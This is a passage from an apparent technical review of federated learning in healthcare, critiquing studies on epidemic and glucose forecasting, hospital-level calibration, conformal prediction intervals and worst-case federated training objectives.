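Clustering can separate hospitals that differ only by chance. Suppose ten hospitals with 100 patients each have the same true mean outcome, and the server divides them into the five with the highest observed averages and the five with the lowest. By chance alone, the two groups' averages will lie about 0.74 points above and below the overall average. The expected squared error of a cluster's average is then about 0.7, compared with 0.1 for the average of all ten hospitals. Clustering on patient characteristics instead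 of outcomes avoids this problem, but the resulting clusters may have little to do with risk. *Personalized Federated Learning Algorithm with Adaptive Clustering for Non-IID IoT Data*, which proposes a clustering method, reports that clustering sometimes produces poor groups.

Each personalised model also needs its own validation. A federation of 25 centres that adopts FedMAP must check the accuracy and calibration of 25 models, each on one centre's patients, and repeat the checks after retraining. With a single shared model, the centres can combine their test results to get a precise overall figure, though they still have to look for failures at individual centres.

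Some methods don't provide a ready-to-use model for a hospital that joins later or wants to use the model without joining. Fine-tuning and Ditto do, because both produce a complete shared model. Huang and Liu's patient clusters also work at new hospitals, since the encoder can assign any patient to a cluster. FedPer doesn't provide an output layer, so a new hospital has to train one on its own outcomes. With FedBN, a new hospital can compute the normalization means and standard deviations from unlabelled records, but it needs outcomes to learn the scale and shift.

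Averaging the parts of the model that each member keeps private would fill the gap, but the result might perform poorly. *Applications of Federated Learning in Mobile Health* (Wang, Du and colleagues, 2023) cites a comparison of FedAvg, FedPer and a third method for recognising people's activities from phone sensors. The more personalised the clients' models were, the worse their average performed as a general model.

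## How reliable are federated forecasts across regions and patients?

The latest value in a series is usually a fair guess at the next one. If a region had 1,000 cases today, it will probably have about 1,000 tomorrow, so a forecasting model can look accurate without improving on that guess. Clients in a forecasting federation can also differ in timing, because an epidemic may reach one region months before another. Forecasts for the later regions can then benefit from training on the earlier ones.

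### A wave that reached Portugal first

Liu and colleagues tested this on COVID-19 in Portugal, Macau and the Chinese province of Guangdong, using 411 days of case counts from each region between November 2021 and January 2023. Their model was an LSTM (long short-term memory network), a recurrent network that learns which earlier information to keep. It used seven days of counts to predict the next day's count or, in further tests, counts up to seven days ahead. FedAvg ran over the internet between servers in Lisbon, Guangzhou and Macau, and weighted the regions equally because each supplied the same number of days. The table gives the nRMSE.

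| Region | Days ahead | Local | Pooled | Shared |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Portugal | 1 | 0.051 | 0.010 | 0.001 |
| Guangdong | 1 | 0.486 | 0.017 | 0.030 |
| Macau | 1 | 0.182 | 0.064 | 0.053 |
| Average | 1 | 0.240 | 0.030 | 0.028 |
| Portugal | 7 | 0.008 | 0.013 | 0.006 |
| Guangdong | 7 | 0.481 | 0.145 | 0.182 |
| Macau | 7 | 0.274 | 0.202 | 0.244 |
| Average | 7 | 0.254 | 0.120 | 0.144 |

For forecasts one day ahead, the shared model cut the average local error by 88% and matched the pooled model. Seven days ahead, it cut the error by 43% and was 20% worse than the pooled model.

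Portugal's Omicron wave fell within the 328 training days, while the largest outbreaks in Guangdong and Macau fell within the 83 test days. A model trained only on Guangdong's data had little to learn from except values near zero. The shared model was also trained on Portugal's complete wave, so it could follow the later outbreaks. Macau's training data included a moderate outbreak, which may be why its local model failed less badly than Guangdong's. Portugal, whose own training data already included a wave, gained only 0.002 at seven days from the shared model.

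Liu and colleagues write that removing Portugal from the federation severely degraded the forecasts for Macau and Guangdong, but they publish no results for a federation of just those two regions. Comparing the full federation with the local models doesn't isolate Portugal's contribution, because each local model lacks data from both of the other regions. Portugal still probably accounts for most of the gain from federation, since neither Macau nor Guangdong had a large wave in its training data for the other to learn from.

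### What the average hides

Guangdong accounts for two thirds of the local models' error in the one-day average, and for 72% of the improvement at one day and 90% at seven days. Its local model had a symmetric percentage error of 100% at one day. For a forecast $F$ and a true count $A$, this measure is the average of $|F-A|/(F+A)$, which reaches 100% only if one of the two is zero every day. The local model must therefore have forecast almost no cases throughout a major outbreak, and most of the average improvement comes from outperforming that forecast.

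The local model for Portugal also looks poorly trained. Its error was six times as large one day ahead as seven days ahead, although the nearer day should be easier to predict. For the one-day forecast, its nRMSE equalled its mean absolute error, which happens only when a model misses by the same amount every day. A little more training would probably have removed this constant offset.

In Macau, the shared model reduced the one-day nRMSE from 0.182 to 0.053 but raised the percentage error from 18% to 40%. At seven days, the percentage error rose from 48% to 61%. Days around the peak affect nRMSE most, whereas the percentage error gives quiet days equal weight. The shared model evidently followed the outbreak better but had larger relative errors when cases were low. That might be more acceptable to a health authority planning hospital beds than to one watching for the start of an outbreak.

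Training was also unstable, and the loss oscillated heavily after round 71 of 200. Liu and colleagues picked the round with the lowest loss after the run finished, and they acknowledge that this may make the shared model look better than it is. They did not test any other stopping or aggregation rule.

### Smoothing, scaling and the missing baseline

Liu and colleagues replaced each daily count with a seven-day average, which made the one-day task easier. Consecutive averages share six of their seven days, so the model only had to predict the change from one day entering the average and another leaving it.

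Averaging Portugal's weekly reports twice made that series even smoother. If one weekly report gives 700 cases and the next gives 1,400, the first pass spreads these out as 100 cases a day and then 200 a day. The second pass turns that jump into a ramp of 114, 129, 143, 157, 171, 186 and 200. Within each week the next value lies on a straight line through the previous ones, which may help explain the shared model's error of only 0.001. The seven daily values contain just one new observation. Liu and colleagues don't specify whether each average ended on its own day or was centred on it. A centred average would start the ramp before the report arrived, giving the model information from the future.

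They also scaled each region's counts to a range from 0 to 1, but didn't state whether the maximum came from the training days or the whole series. Suppose Guangdong's highest count was 500 in the training period and 10,000 in the test period. Scaling by the whole series would keep the training data at or below 0.05 and make the outbreak peak at 1, the same height as Portugal's wave. Scaling by the training period would make the outbreak peak at 20, far above any value in the training data.

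Liu and colleagues describe Guangdong's training data as mostly flat and very close to zero. This suggests that they used the whole series, although a single short spike in training would also leave most days near zero. If they did use the whole series, the model benefited from information about the height of a future outbreak, and the lessons from Portugal might transfer less well in real use.

The study also lacks a simple statistical forecast for comparison, such as an ARIMA model, which extrapolates from a series' recent values and errors. Even persistence, which repeats the latest value, would have been hard to beat one day ahead. If a smoothed curve rises once from near zero to its peak and falls back, its daily changes add up to at most twice the peak. Over 83 days, the mean absolute error of persistence is then at most 2/83, or 2.4%, of the peak. The shared model's error was 2.2%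 in Guangdong and 2.6% in Macau. Two full waves would double the limit, so persistence would not necessarily have been more accurate, but a very low one-day error is still weak evidence that the network learned how epidemics spread. At seven days, the limit for persistence rises to 17%, compared with errors of 14% and 13% for the shared model, so either method could have been more accurate.

### 400 German counties with privacy noise

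*Differentially private federated learning for localized control of infectious disease dynamics* tests a small neural network on COVID-19 data from November 2020 and March 2022. The network uses ten days of case counts from one of 400 German counties to predict that county's count seven days later.

They also measured what privacy protection costs, because model updates can reveal something about a client's records. In each round, a random sample of counties trains the model. Each county shortens its update to a maximum length $S$ of 0.5, and the server averages the updates and adds random noise to every parameter. The noise has a standard deviation of

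$$\sigma = \frac{S\,c}{m},$$

where $m$ is the expected number of counties per round and $c$ depends on the privacy budget $\varepsilon$. With a budget of $\varepsilon$, including or excluding any one county can change the probability of any resulting model by a factor of at most $e^{\varepsilon}$, apart from a small probability of failure. The factor is 7.4 for $\varepsilon = 2$ and 1.6 for $\varepsilon = 0.5$, so a smaller budget gives stronger protection.

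The table shows averages over 15 runs. R² is 1 for perfect forecasts, 0 for forecasts no better than always predicting the overall mean, and negative for worse ones.

| Privacy budget | R², Nov. 2020 | Percentage error, Nov. 2020 | R², March 2022 | Percentage error, March 2022 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No noise | 0.95 | 25% | 0.93 | 16% |
| ε = 2 | 0.94 | 26% | 0.88 | 21% |
| ε = 1 | −0.01 | 72% | −0.53 | 69% |
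| ε = 0.5 | −407 | 1,360% | −1,140 | 1,960% |

Moderate privacy protection reduced accuracy only slightly on average, but stronger protection made the forecasts useless. The noise also made results vary more between runs. In March 2022, the standard deviation of R² was 0.09 with $\varepsilon = 2$ and 0.01 without noise. A health authority would normally train one model, not 15, and could get one of the worse ones.

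This kind of protection suits large federations because, for the same $c$, a round with three clients needs 13 times as much noise as a round with 40. The federation of Portugal, Macau and Guangdong could therefore hardly offer it.

### Why random windows flatter the score

The researchers cut each county's series into overlapping windows and chose a random 10% of them for testing. If a test window covers 5 to 14 March and predicts the count for 21 March, for example, the neighbouring windows predict 20 and 22 March, and there is a 99% chance that at least one of them is in the training data. The counts are seven-day averages, so each neighbouring target shares six of its seven days with the test target. The model can therefore do well on the test by interpolating between targets from its training data.

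A health authority making the forecast on 14 March would have no counts for 20 or 22 March. It would also lack the smoothed value for 14 March, because the averages are centred and that value includes cases from 15 to 17 March.

Differences in county size raise R² further. Berlin has 3.7 million inhabitants, while the median county has fewer than 150,000. If the standard deviation of the counts equals their mean and every forecast is off by 20%, R² is $1 - 0.04\times 2 = 0.92$. Most of this R² comes from predicting more cases in large counties than in small ones, a difference already visible in the latest counts. In the actual results, R² was higher in November 2020 than in March 2022 even though the percentage error was also higher.

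The comparison between models with and without noise is more trustworthy than the scores, because the study ran the same test on both. But the study includes no local model, pooled model or persistence forecast, so it doesn't show whether a county gains by joining or whether the shared model beats repeating the latest count.

### Communities that mostly report zero

The researchers also wanted to forecast for Germany's 10,786 communities, whose median population is 1,832. They had no case data at that level, so they divided each county's cases among its communities at random, in proportion to population. They did not report the scores, which they say looked much better than the forecasts really were. They noticed the problem because the scores did not get worse as they added more privacy noise, even at $\varepsilon = 0.3$, a level that had ruined the county forecasts.

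A community of 1,832 people in a county of 147,524 has 1.2% of the population. If the county has 40 cases a day, the community can expect 0.5 a day and will have none on about 61% of days. A model that has learned nothing about the epidemic and always predicts zero is then exactly right on most days and has an average error of only half a case. Percentage errors don't solve this problem, because they are undefined when the true count is zero.

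Smoothing the community series removed many zeros but left very small values, and the scores still did not respond to noise. The random allocation may also be a cause, because it adds variation that no model can predict, which may hide the effect of extra noise in the model. The researchers conclude that they need real community data. Real data would also contain local clusters, such as an outbreak in a care home, which random allocation spreads across the county.

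### Epidemics simulated on an airline network

Simulations let researchers change one feature of a federation at a time. In *Towards the efficacy of federated prediction for epidemics on networks*, Fu, Li and colleagues (2024) simulated seven kinds of epidemic on a network of 600 airports with 22,352 connections. Each airport stands for a community that can be, for example, susceptible, infected or recovered. The models predicted these states ten time steps ahead. The researchers trained the models on the first 20% of each epidemic, validated them on the next 10% and tested them on the last 70%, so the test measured forecasting rather than interpolation.

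Pooled models predicted between 97.7% and 99.9% of the states correctly. Fu and colleagues point out that these figures mean little, because most communities keep the same state from one step to the next. In some of the simulated epidemics, recovered communities never change again. The researchers therefore relied instead on cross-entropy, which penalises confident mistakes, and on the error in the predicted share of infected communities.

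On those measures, forecasts got worse as the number of clients rose towards 16. Adding clients split the same network into smaller pieces without adding data, so with 16 clients each had only 37 or 38 airports. FedProx lost accuracy more slowly than FedAvg as clients were added. In an example with four or eight clients, most clients did better with a shared model than alone, although a few did slightly worse.

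How the network was divided also mattered. Grouping closely connected airports worked best when there were few clients but failed when there were many, probably because some groups became very small. A method that kept the groups equal in size while cutting few connections worked well in both cases. Public health authorities can't redraw borders to suit a model, but they could combine very small districts into one client.

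Fu and colleagues simulated missing reports by relabelling some infected communities as susceptible in the training data of one, two or three of six clients. Errors rose with the share of missing reports and the number of clients affected. These gaps are hard to repair because they look like a genuine absence of disease. The German county data carry a similar risk because that study's researchers treated missing reports as zero cases.

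Forecasts also tended to get worse as the simulated disease became more infectious. A faster epidemic gives a model more changes to learn from, but it makes each community's state more random. These simulations leave out the changes in behaviour, testing and policy that occur in real epidemics.

### Glucose forecasts and rare extremes

When each client is one patient, a rare event can be almost absent from a client's data. In *FedGlu*, Dave, Vyas and colleagues (2024) forecast the glucose levels of 125 people with type 1 diabetes from two hours of sensor readings. Readings below 70 mg/dL, which can be dangerous, made up about 1.7% of the median patient's data. If that share were 0.2%, a patient measured every five minutes would have only about 17 low readings in a month.

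Ordinary training minimises the average squared error, so it mostly rewards accuracy in the normal range. Dave and colleagues added a penalty for errors at the extremes. For a true value $y$ and a forecast $\hat y$, their loss is

$$(y-\hat y)^2 + a\,|y-\hat y|\,(y-125)^2,$$

where $a$ is $\alpha$ for low readings, $1-\alpha$ for readings above 180 and zero in between. If the true value is 60 and the model predicts 80, the squared error is 400. With $\alpha = 0.5$ the penalty adds 42,250.

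FedGlu first trains a shared model with the ordinary squared error, then each patient's device fine-tunes it with the new loss. The table gives the percentage of forecasts that could hide a dangerously high or low glucose value or show one as the other. It covers 113 patients at Texas Children's Hospital and the 12 people in OhioT1DM, a public dataset. The training and test periods were separate.

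| Model | Texas, squared error | Texas, new loss | OhioT1DM, squared error | OhioT1DM, new loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Local | 2.39 | 1.18 | 2.33 | 0.72 |
| Federated | 2.53 | 0.74 | 2.36 | 0.50 |
| Pooled | 2.07 | 0.51 | 2.06 | 0.38 |

With squared error as the loss, federated training was slightly worse than local training. Most of the improvement came from the new loss, which halved the local models' failures in Texas and cut them by more than two thirds in OhioT1DM. FedGlu then reduced the remaining failures by about a third. Its errors were smaller than the local model's for 105 of 125 patients at low glucose and 122 of 123 at high glucose, but smaller than the pooled model's for only 21 and 15 patients, respectively. The new loss also raised the average error over all readings because it made predictions in the normal range somewhat less accurate.

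FedGlu's design may explain much of its gap to the pooled model. The pooled model applied the new loss to all patients' low readings, while FedGlu applied it only during fine-tuning, when each device had just its own. The pooled model's large advantage was among patients with very few low readings. Using the new loss in the shared training as well might narrow the gap, but Dave and colleagues left a single-stage version for later work.

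### Glucose forecasts without a server

Piao, Zhu and colleagues (2024), in *Privacy Preserved Blood Glucose Level Cross-Prediction*, removed the central server. Each device averages its model with those of a few other devices and then trains on its own data. The final shared model is the average of all the devices' models. The study reports 298 participants in four datasets, though the figures for each dataset add up to 293. The models predicted glucose 30 minutes ahead and were tested on the last part of each person's record. The table shows the root mean square error in mg/dL.

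| Model | OhioT1DM (12 people) | ABC4D (25) | CTR3 (30) | REPLACE-BG (226) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pooled linear regression | 21.48 | 27.14 | 22.95 | 23.31 |
| Pooled LSTM | 19.65 | 22.42 | 20.02 | 20.31 |
| LSTM with FedAvg | 19.65 | 22.27 | 20.00 | 20.33 |
| LSTM without a server | 19.66 | 22.28 | 20.00 | 20.34 |

Keeping the data apart reduced accuracy very little here, and so did removing the server. The comparison with linear regression shows that the network learned more than a simple trend. The study doesn't report a persistence forecast, which would repeat the current glucose value and so, by definition, lag 30 minutes behind real changes. The predictions it measured lagged by about 5 to 10 minutes on average.

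Patients with plenty of data gained little from the federation. Fine-tuning the shared model reduced their error by 0.40 to 0.83 mg/dL, or about 2% to 4%, compared with training a personal model from scratch. The practical benefit is greater for new patients, who have no data for a personal model. A shared model trained on the 12 people in OhioT1DM had an error of 20.73 in REPLACE-BG, compared with 20.34 for a model trained on REPLACE-BG's own participants. In ABC4D the difference was larger, 23.61 against 22.28.

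Phones in a federation are often switched off or busy. Piao and colleagues found that accuracy held up until more than 70% of the devices were inactive at a time, if devices exchanged models with random partners. Accuracy fell more when each device could communicate only with its neighbours in a ring.

These results are compatible with FedGlu's. An average over all readings mostly reflects ordinary values, and every patient has many of those. The gap between federated and pooled training is more likely to appear in the rare low readings.

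### Starting from a pretrained forecasting model

A foundation model learns from a large collection of other series before a client uses it, so the client needs partners less. Ali, Lisle and colleagues (2025), in *Fine-Tuning Foundation Models with Federated Learning*, adapted a small version of Amazon's Chronos forecasting model to heart signals. They used 20 clients in three set-ups. In the third, 19 had electrocardiograms (ECG) and one had impedance cardiograms (ICG), which record changes in the chest's electrical resistance as the heart pumps. The table gives the root mean square error.

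| Set-up | Untuned | Local | FedAvg | FedProx |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Similar clients, one or two people each | 0.091 | 0.049 | 0.061 | 0.058 |
| 20 recording sites of very different size | 0.146 | 0.086 | 0.083 | 0.082 |
| One odd client: results for ECG | 0.091 | 0.045 | 0.056 | 0.058 |
| One odd client: results for ICG | 0.061 | 0.041 | 0.065 | 0.074 |

Local fine-tuning performed best in the first and third set-ups. In the first, each client's model was trained and tested on the same one or two people, so it could learn the shape of their heartbeats. Sharing would probably do better in tests on patients no client had seen.

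The client with ICG data had the worst results. FedAvg gave it a less accurate model than the untuned original, and FedProx gave it an even less accurate one. A final stage of local adaptation left the error at 0.068, perhaps because this stage penalised movement away from the shared model. An average over all 20 clients would largely hide this client's poor results.

In the second set-up, sharing helped slightly. The sites had between 11 and 8,910 training recordings, and Ali and colleagues weighted the average error by the size of each site's test set, so the result is weak evidence about the smallest sites, which had the most to gain. The forecasts covered 64 readings at 500 readings per second, or about an eighth of a second, which is far too short to warn a doctor of a future event.

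### Patient trajectories cut into pieces

Training a model to forecast far ahead requires long, unbroken records, which a federation may not have. Wei, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Trajectory Heterogeneity in Federated World Model Learning*, used MIMIC-IV to predict patients' measurements from 1 to 32 hours ahead in eight groups of diseases. They assigned each hour of a stay to one of 30 or 50 artificial clients by how severe the illness was at that time, so when a patient got much better or worse, the record continued at another client.

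A 48-hour stay contains 17 complete 32-hour windows. If the patient moves to another client after 24 hours, neither client has a complete window. With eight-hour windows, the same split leaves 34 of 41. Among patients with diseases of the nervous system and senses, 68% to 98% had records in more than one severity band, depending on the score and the number of bands.

Only a tenth of the clients trained in each of the five rounds, so at least half never took part. Together, the two restrictions limited training to between 8% and 21% of the 32-hour windows in the pooled data. FedAvg's error was higher in 15 of 16 comparisons when patients were divided into finer severity bands.

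Wei and colleagues compared ten federated algorithms and found only small gains. FedProx reduced the average error by 0.56%, with no consistent improvement at 32 hours. The small gains are understandable because a better rule for combining models can't restore windows that no client could use. More rounds would reach more clients but wouldn't rejoin the divided stays.

The division by severity is artificial, but something similar happens when a patient moves between hospitals or care units that train separately. A federation could reduce the loss by keeping each stay with one client. The forecasts also used information that a doctor would not have, namely the treatments each patient went on to receive.

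### What a sound test needs

Researchers should test a forecast under the conditions in which it will be used. They can choose a date, train on the reports that had arrived by then, and forecast the following days, then move the date forward a week and repeat. Smoothing has to use only past days, and scaling has to use a maximum known at the time. Researchers also have to leave out training windows whose targets fall after the chosen date and any later corrections to the counts. They need a separate validation period, before the test begins, to choose the training round.

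Every result also needs a persistence forecast beside it. The comparison can be expressed as a skill score:

$$\text{skill} = 1 - \frac{\text{error of the model}}{\text{error of persistence}}.$$

A model with an error of 0.14 has a skill of 0.30 if the error of persistence is 0.20, but −0.40 if it is 0.10. None of the three epidemic studies reports a comparison with persistence. For series with a weekly pattern, repeating the value from the same day last week is a fairer baseline than repeating yesterday's. Always predicting zero should be another baseline for communities with few cases.

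Researchers should report errors separately for each region and each forecast horizon, since a federated model can match a model trained on pooled data at one day ahead but do worse at seven. They should also report errors separately for rising and falling phases of an epidemic, and for low and normal glucose, because the rarer condition is often the one that requires action.

The 83 test days in Macau and Guangdong produced many daily error measurements, but they mostly show how the model handled one large outbreak in each region, so this long test period may still be a small sample. Testing whether data from one region's wave improves forecasts for another would require several waves, including some that reach all regions at once. It would also require repeating the training without the region that had its wave first.

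## Can every hospital and patient group trust the model's risk estimates?

In the eICU federation of Tertulino and colleagues, mortality ranged from 5.3% at one hospital to 17.5% at another. If these two hospitals were the same size and nothing in the records explained the difference, a shared model could predict an average risk of 11.4% at both. The model would be calibrated on average over the two hospitals, but would overstate risk by 6.1 percentage points at the first and understate it by 6.1 points at the second.

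If the error is a constant shift in the log-odds, a patient with a predicted risk of 20% has an actual risk of about 10% at the first hospital and 29% at the second. A doctor at the second hospital who acts on predicted risks above 25% would not act on this one, even though the patient's actual risk is above that threshold.

The problem barely affects the usual summary scores. The AUC at each hospital stays the same. If the model gave every patient a risk of 11.4%, its Brier score would be 0.101, compared with 0.097 for a model that gave each patient their hospital's true average risk.

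Studies nevertheless tend to report overall calibration. In *Concordance and validity of federated versus centralized analyses in treatment-resistant depression*, the pooled and federated models had the same Brier score, 0.18, and the pooled model passed a standard calibration test. This is good evidence that federation did no harm overall, but a model whose errors cancel between sites could pass the same test. The Brier score isn't very informative here either. The published sensitivity, specificity and predictive value imply that about 26% of patients had the outcome, and giving every patient that risk would score 0.19, almost as good as the models' 0.18.

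### Correcting the risks at one hospital

Recalibration keeps the shared model and adjusts its predictions to fit the hospital's own outcomes. *Tabular foundation models are not a shortcut to calibrated clinical risk prediction* (2026) compares three forms of it in simulations, using 100 or 500 local records:

- An intercept correction moves every patient's log-odds by the same amount.
- Logistic recalibration also fits a slope, as in Platt scaling, which makes the predictions more or less extreme.
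- Isotonic regression fits a step-shaped curve that can take any form as long as it never falls.

The intercept needs the least data. Its precision depends mainly on the number of deaths, as the standard error of the hospital's average risk shows:

| Local patients | Deaths expected at 5.3% | Standard error | Deaths expected at 17.5% | Standard error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 5 | 2.2 points | 18 | 3.8 points |
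| 500 | 27 | 1.0 point | 88 | 1.7 points |
| 2,000 | 106 | 0.5 points | 350 | 0.8 points |

A correction based on five deaths is enough to improve on an error of 6.1 points, but it would usually have made the shared model worse if the model had been off by only one point. The number of outcomes a hospital needs therefore depends on how wrong the model is. As a rough guide, the relative error of the corrected average is one divided by the square root of the number of deaths, or 20% for 25 deaths and 10% for 100.

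A slope is harder to estimate. If the predicted log-odds have a standard deviation of 1, then with 27 deaths the slope has a standard error of about 0.2, so a model that needs no correction could easily get a slope of 0.7 or 1.3. A very small sample can make estimation impossible. If an outcome affects 3% of patients, as in one of the simulated settings, a sample of 100 has a 5% chance of containing no cases.

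A hospital without predictions linked to outcomes may still know how common the outcome is. *ARMD-Predict* (2026), which predicts antibiotic resistance before laboratory cultures are ready, lets an outside hospital enter the local frequency of resistance and adjusts the predictions accordingly. The researchers tested this by training the model on three sites and applying it to a fourth. The standard correction multiplies each patient's odds by the ratio of the local odds to the training odds. If the frequency is 11.4% in the training data and 5.3% locally, the correction multiplies the odds by 0.43, which lowers a prediction of 20% to 10%.

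This shortcut can count the same difference twice. Suppose the second hospital has 17.5% mortality because its patients are older, and the model already predicts 17.5% on average because it accounts for their ages. Adjusting for the higher mortality would raise a correct prediction of 17.5% to 26%. Recalibrating on the hospital's own outcomes avoids this mistake because it compares deaths with the model's predictions for the same patients.

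### How conformal prediction makes an interval

A forecast of a number, such as length of stay, also needs a range. Conformal prediction builds one from the model's past errors, without assuming that they follow a particular distribution. Xu, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Federated Conditional Conformal Prediction via Generative Models*, describe the basic version, which works as follows for 90% coverage:

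1. Set aside $n$ patients with known outcomes whom the model has not trained on.
2. Calculate the absolute error of the model's prediction for each.
3. Sort the errors and take the one at position $0.9(n+1)$, rounded up. Call it $\tau$.
4. For a new patient, report the prediction plus or minus $\tau$.

With 99 calibration patients, $\tau$ is the 90th smallest error. If that is 4 days, a patient with a predicted stay of 7 days gets an interval of 3 to 11 days. When the new patient's error is ranked with the 99 old ones, it is equally likely to take any of the 100 places, so it has a 90% chance of being no larger than $\tau$. With eight patients, step 3 requires a ninth error, which doesn't exist, so only an unlimited interval guarantees 90% coverage. A hospital therefore needs at least nine calibration patients for a finite 90% interval.

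The guarantee holds only if new patients come from the same distribution as the calibration patients. Suppose two equally large hospitals pool their errors and get $\tau = 4$ days. The errors are normally distributed around zero, with a standard deviation of 1.7 days at the first hospital and 3.0 at the second. The ±4-day interval then covers 98% of patients at the first and 82% at the second, or 90% overall. Covering 90% of patients at each hospital would take ±2.8 days at the first and ±4.9 at the second.

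For yes-or-no outcomes, the method gives a set of possible answers instead of a range, and coverage can be even less informative. If every patient's set contains only "survives", the sets include the true outcome for 95% of patients at the hospital with 5.3% mortality and 82% at the one with 17.5%, but for none of the patients who die.

### Coverage at hospitals that differ

The clearest test with real hospitals is *When Average Calibration Fails* (Shahid, 2026), which used brain scans from 20 institutions and a model that marks tumour tissue. A variant of conformal prediction sets the threshold for marking tissue so that the model misses at most 10% of the tumour on average. The table shows averages over three random splits of the scans.

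| Source of the threshold | Institutions above 10% missed | Worst institution | Marked volume as a multiple of the tumour |
|---|---|---|---|
| All scans pooled | 8.0 of 20 | 17.8% | 1.5 |
| Each institution's own scans | 1.3 | 11.1% | 83.2 |
| Own thresholds, averaged by size | 8.3 | 18.6% | 1.4 |
| Own thresholds, averaged equally | 1.7 | 11.3% | 2.3 |
| Shrinkage | 2.7 | 12.5% | 2.0 |

Local thresholds protect each institution but are useless at small ones. The method adds a safety margin of $1/(n+1)$ to the observed error, where $n$ is the number of scans. With five scans, that margin alone is 17%, which forces a threshold so conservative that the model marks almost everything as tumour. Equal averaging works because these very conservative thresholds from small institutions raise the shared average, whereas weighting by size gives them very little influence.

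Shrinkage mixes each institution's error curve with the federation's. An institution with $n$ calibration scans gives its own curve a weight of $n/(n+n_0)$, so when $n_0$ is 19, an institution with 19 scans gives both curves equal weight. Shahid chose the value 19 using test scans, so the reported result is probably somewhat optimistic.

The count of eight institutions is weaker evidence than it looks, because even if all 20 had a long-run miss rate of exactly 10%, chance would put many of them above 10% in a small test set. The result for the largest institution is more convincing, and it shows that large hospitals can be badly served too. The pooled threshold missed 15.0% of the tumour there, in a test set made up of half of its 382 patients.

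Pooling can also make intervals far too wide. Liu, Levis and colleagues (2024), in *Multi-Source Conformal Inference Under Distribution Shift*, simulated five sites with 3,000 patients each and large differences in patients and outcomes. With ordinary errors, pooled intervals averaged five times the width of those from their federated method. With errors scaled to each patient's expected variability, pooled coverage fell below 90%. Their method calculates one threshold from the target site's patients and one from each other site's patients, weighted to resemble the target's. It then averages the thresholds, giving little weight to sites whose thresholds are far from the target's.

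One study applied a federated method to 3,457 Norwood operations, a form of heart surgery for children, in four regions of the United States. The median hospital stay was 40 days. For one patient in the South, the method's 80% interval for length of stay was more than 30 days shorter than the interval based on southern data alone. Pooling the data from all four regions gave similar intervals to the federated method, so the regions probably differed little. The intervals were meant for patients whose length of stay was missing, so nobody can check whether those patients' true stays fell inside them.

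Xu and colleagues tested a different approach on MIMIC-IV, eICU and two other hospitals, and on epidemics in American and Japanese regions. Their method learns to convert each client's data into a common bell-shaped distribution, builds the intervals in that form and then converts them back. Coverage was close to 90% in both health tests, while the same kind of interval without the conversion often covered too few cases. However, they plot only the overall coverage for each field, so it could be 98% at one hospital and 82% at another. The guarantee also depends on an accurate conversion, which is hard to learn for a hospital with few patients.

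Other federated versions each correct for one kind of difference. *Efficient Conformal Prediction under Data Heterogeneity* (2023) allows patient characteristics to vary between clients but assumes that $P(y\mid x)$ is the same everywhere. *Conformal Prediction for Federated Uncertainty Quantification Under Label Shift* (2023) allows outcome frequencies to vary but assumes that patients with the same outcome have the same distribution of characteristics everywhere. Neither assumption holds if one hospital transfers its dying patients to a hospice.

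A hospital with enough patients can avoid these assumptions by calibrating alone. Its actual coverage will typically be within about 3 points of 90% with 99 calibration patients, but within about 9 points with only nine. *Multi-Agent Conformal Prediction with Personalized Statistical Validity* (2026) found the same trade-off in experiments with 11 clients. Coverage varied widely when clients calibrated alone, and methods that combined clients' thresholds without correcting for differences between clients missed the target.

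### Training for the worst-served hospital

Recalibration and conformal prediction take the model as given. Another option is to change what training tries to achieve. Mohri, Sivek and Suresh (2019), in *Agnostic Federated Learning*, replace the average loss with the worst loss over all possible mixtures of clients:

$$\min_w \max_{\lambda} \sum_k \lambda_k F_k(w), \qquad \lambda_k \ge 0,\quad \sum_k \lambda_k = 1.$$

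The weights $\lambda_k$ no longer depend on the number of records. For any model $w$, the maximum puts all the weight on the client with the highest loss, so training reduces that client's loss until another client's loss is higher.

Agnostic training looks only at the worst client. Li, Sanjabi and colleagues (2019), in *Fair Resource Allocation in Federated Learning*, propose a compromise called q-FFL, which raises each client's loss to a power:

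$$\min_w \sum_k \frac{p_k}{q+1}\,F_k(w)^{q+1}.$$

Here $p_k$ is the client's usual weight. Setting $q=0$ gives the ordinary average, and a larger $q$ puts more emphasis on clients with high losses. In the earlier example of two hospitals and one parameter, the results are:

| Objective | Shared value | Loss at A | Loss at B | Average loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average loss ($q=0$) | 8.00 | 32.0 | 8.0 | 20.0 |
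| q-FFL, $q=1$ | 7.16 | 25.6 | 16.1 | 20.9 |
| q-FFL, $q=5$ | 6.81 | 23.2 | 20.4 | 21.8 |
| Agnostic | 6.67 | 22.2 | 22.2 | 22.2 |

Setting $q=1$ achieves most of hospital A's gain and only slightly worsens the average. Full equality reduces A's loss by 9.8 but raises B's by 14.2.

The cost varied in experiments, none of which used health data. The table gives accuracy in percent.

| Data and objective | Worst-served clients, before and after | Overall, before and after |
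|---|---|---|
| Census incomes, agnostic | 69.6 → 71.5 | 82.1 → 80.1 |
| Clothing images, agnostic | 71.2 → 74.5 | 81.8 → 82.3 |
| Vehicle sensors, $q=5$ | 43.0 → 69.9 | 87.3 → 87.7 |
| Synthetic data, $q=1$ | 18.8 → 31.1 | 80.8 → 79.0 |

In the census data, the worst-served group was the 413 people with doctorates, compared with 32,148 without. Their score rose by about as many points as the whole population's score fell. In the vehicle sensor data, the worst-served clients gained a lot with almost no overall loss, perhaps because a flexible enough model can serve unusual clients without doing much worse on the others.

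A high loss at a hospital doesn't necessarily mean that the model serves it poorly. A model that gave each of the two eICU hospitals its correct average risk would still have a log loss of 0.21 at the one with 5.3% mortality and 0.46 at the one with 17.5%, because outcomes are easier to predict when deaths are rarer. If a model must give every patient the same risk, agnostic training chooses 17.5%, which matches the second hospital's mortality but is more than three times the first's. Measuring how far each hospital's loss exceeds that of a good local model would better identify the hospitals that are badly served, but a small hospital may not have such a model.

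A hospital with few patients can also pull the model towards its own chance results, because the theoretical guarantee for agnostic training depends on the size of the smallest client, as *Communication-Efficient Agnostic Federated Averaging* (2021) points out. Mohri and colleagues suggest grouping similar clients and penalising weights that stray far from the clients' shares of the data. According to *First-Order Softmax Weighted Switching Gradient Method for Distributed Stochastic Minimax Optimization* (2026), when several clients have similar losses, the client with the highest loss may change from round to round, which makes the model oscillate. *FedeRage* (2026) limits how far the weights can move from their starting values, so a federation can choose a point between average and worst-case training.

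### Differences between patient groups

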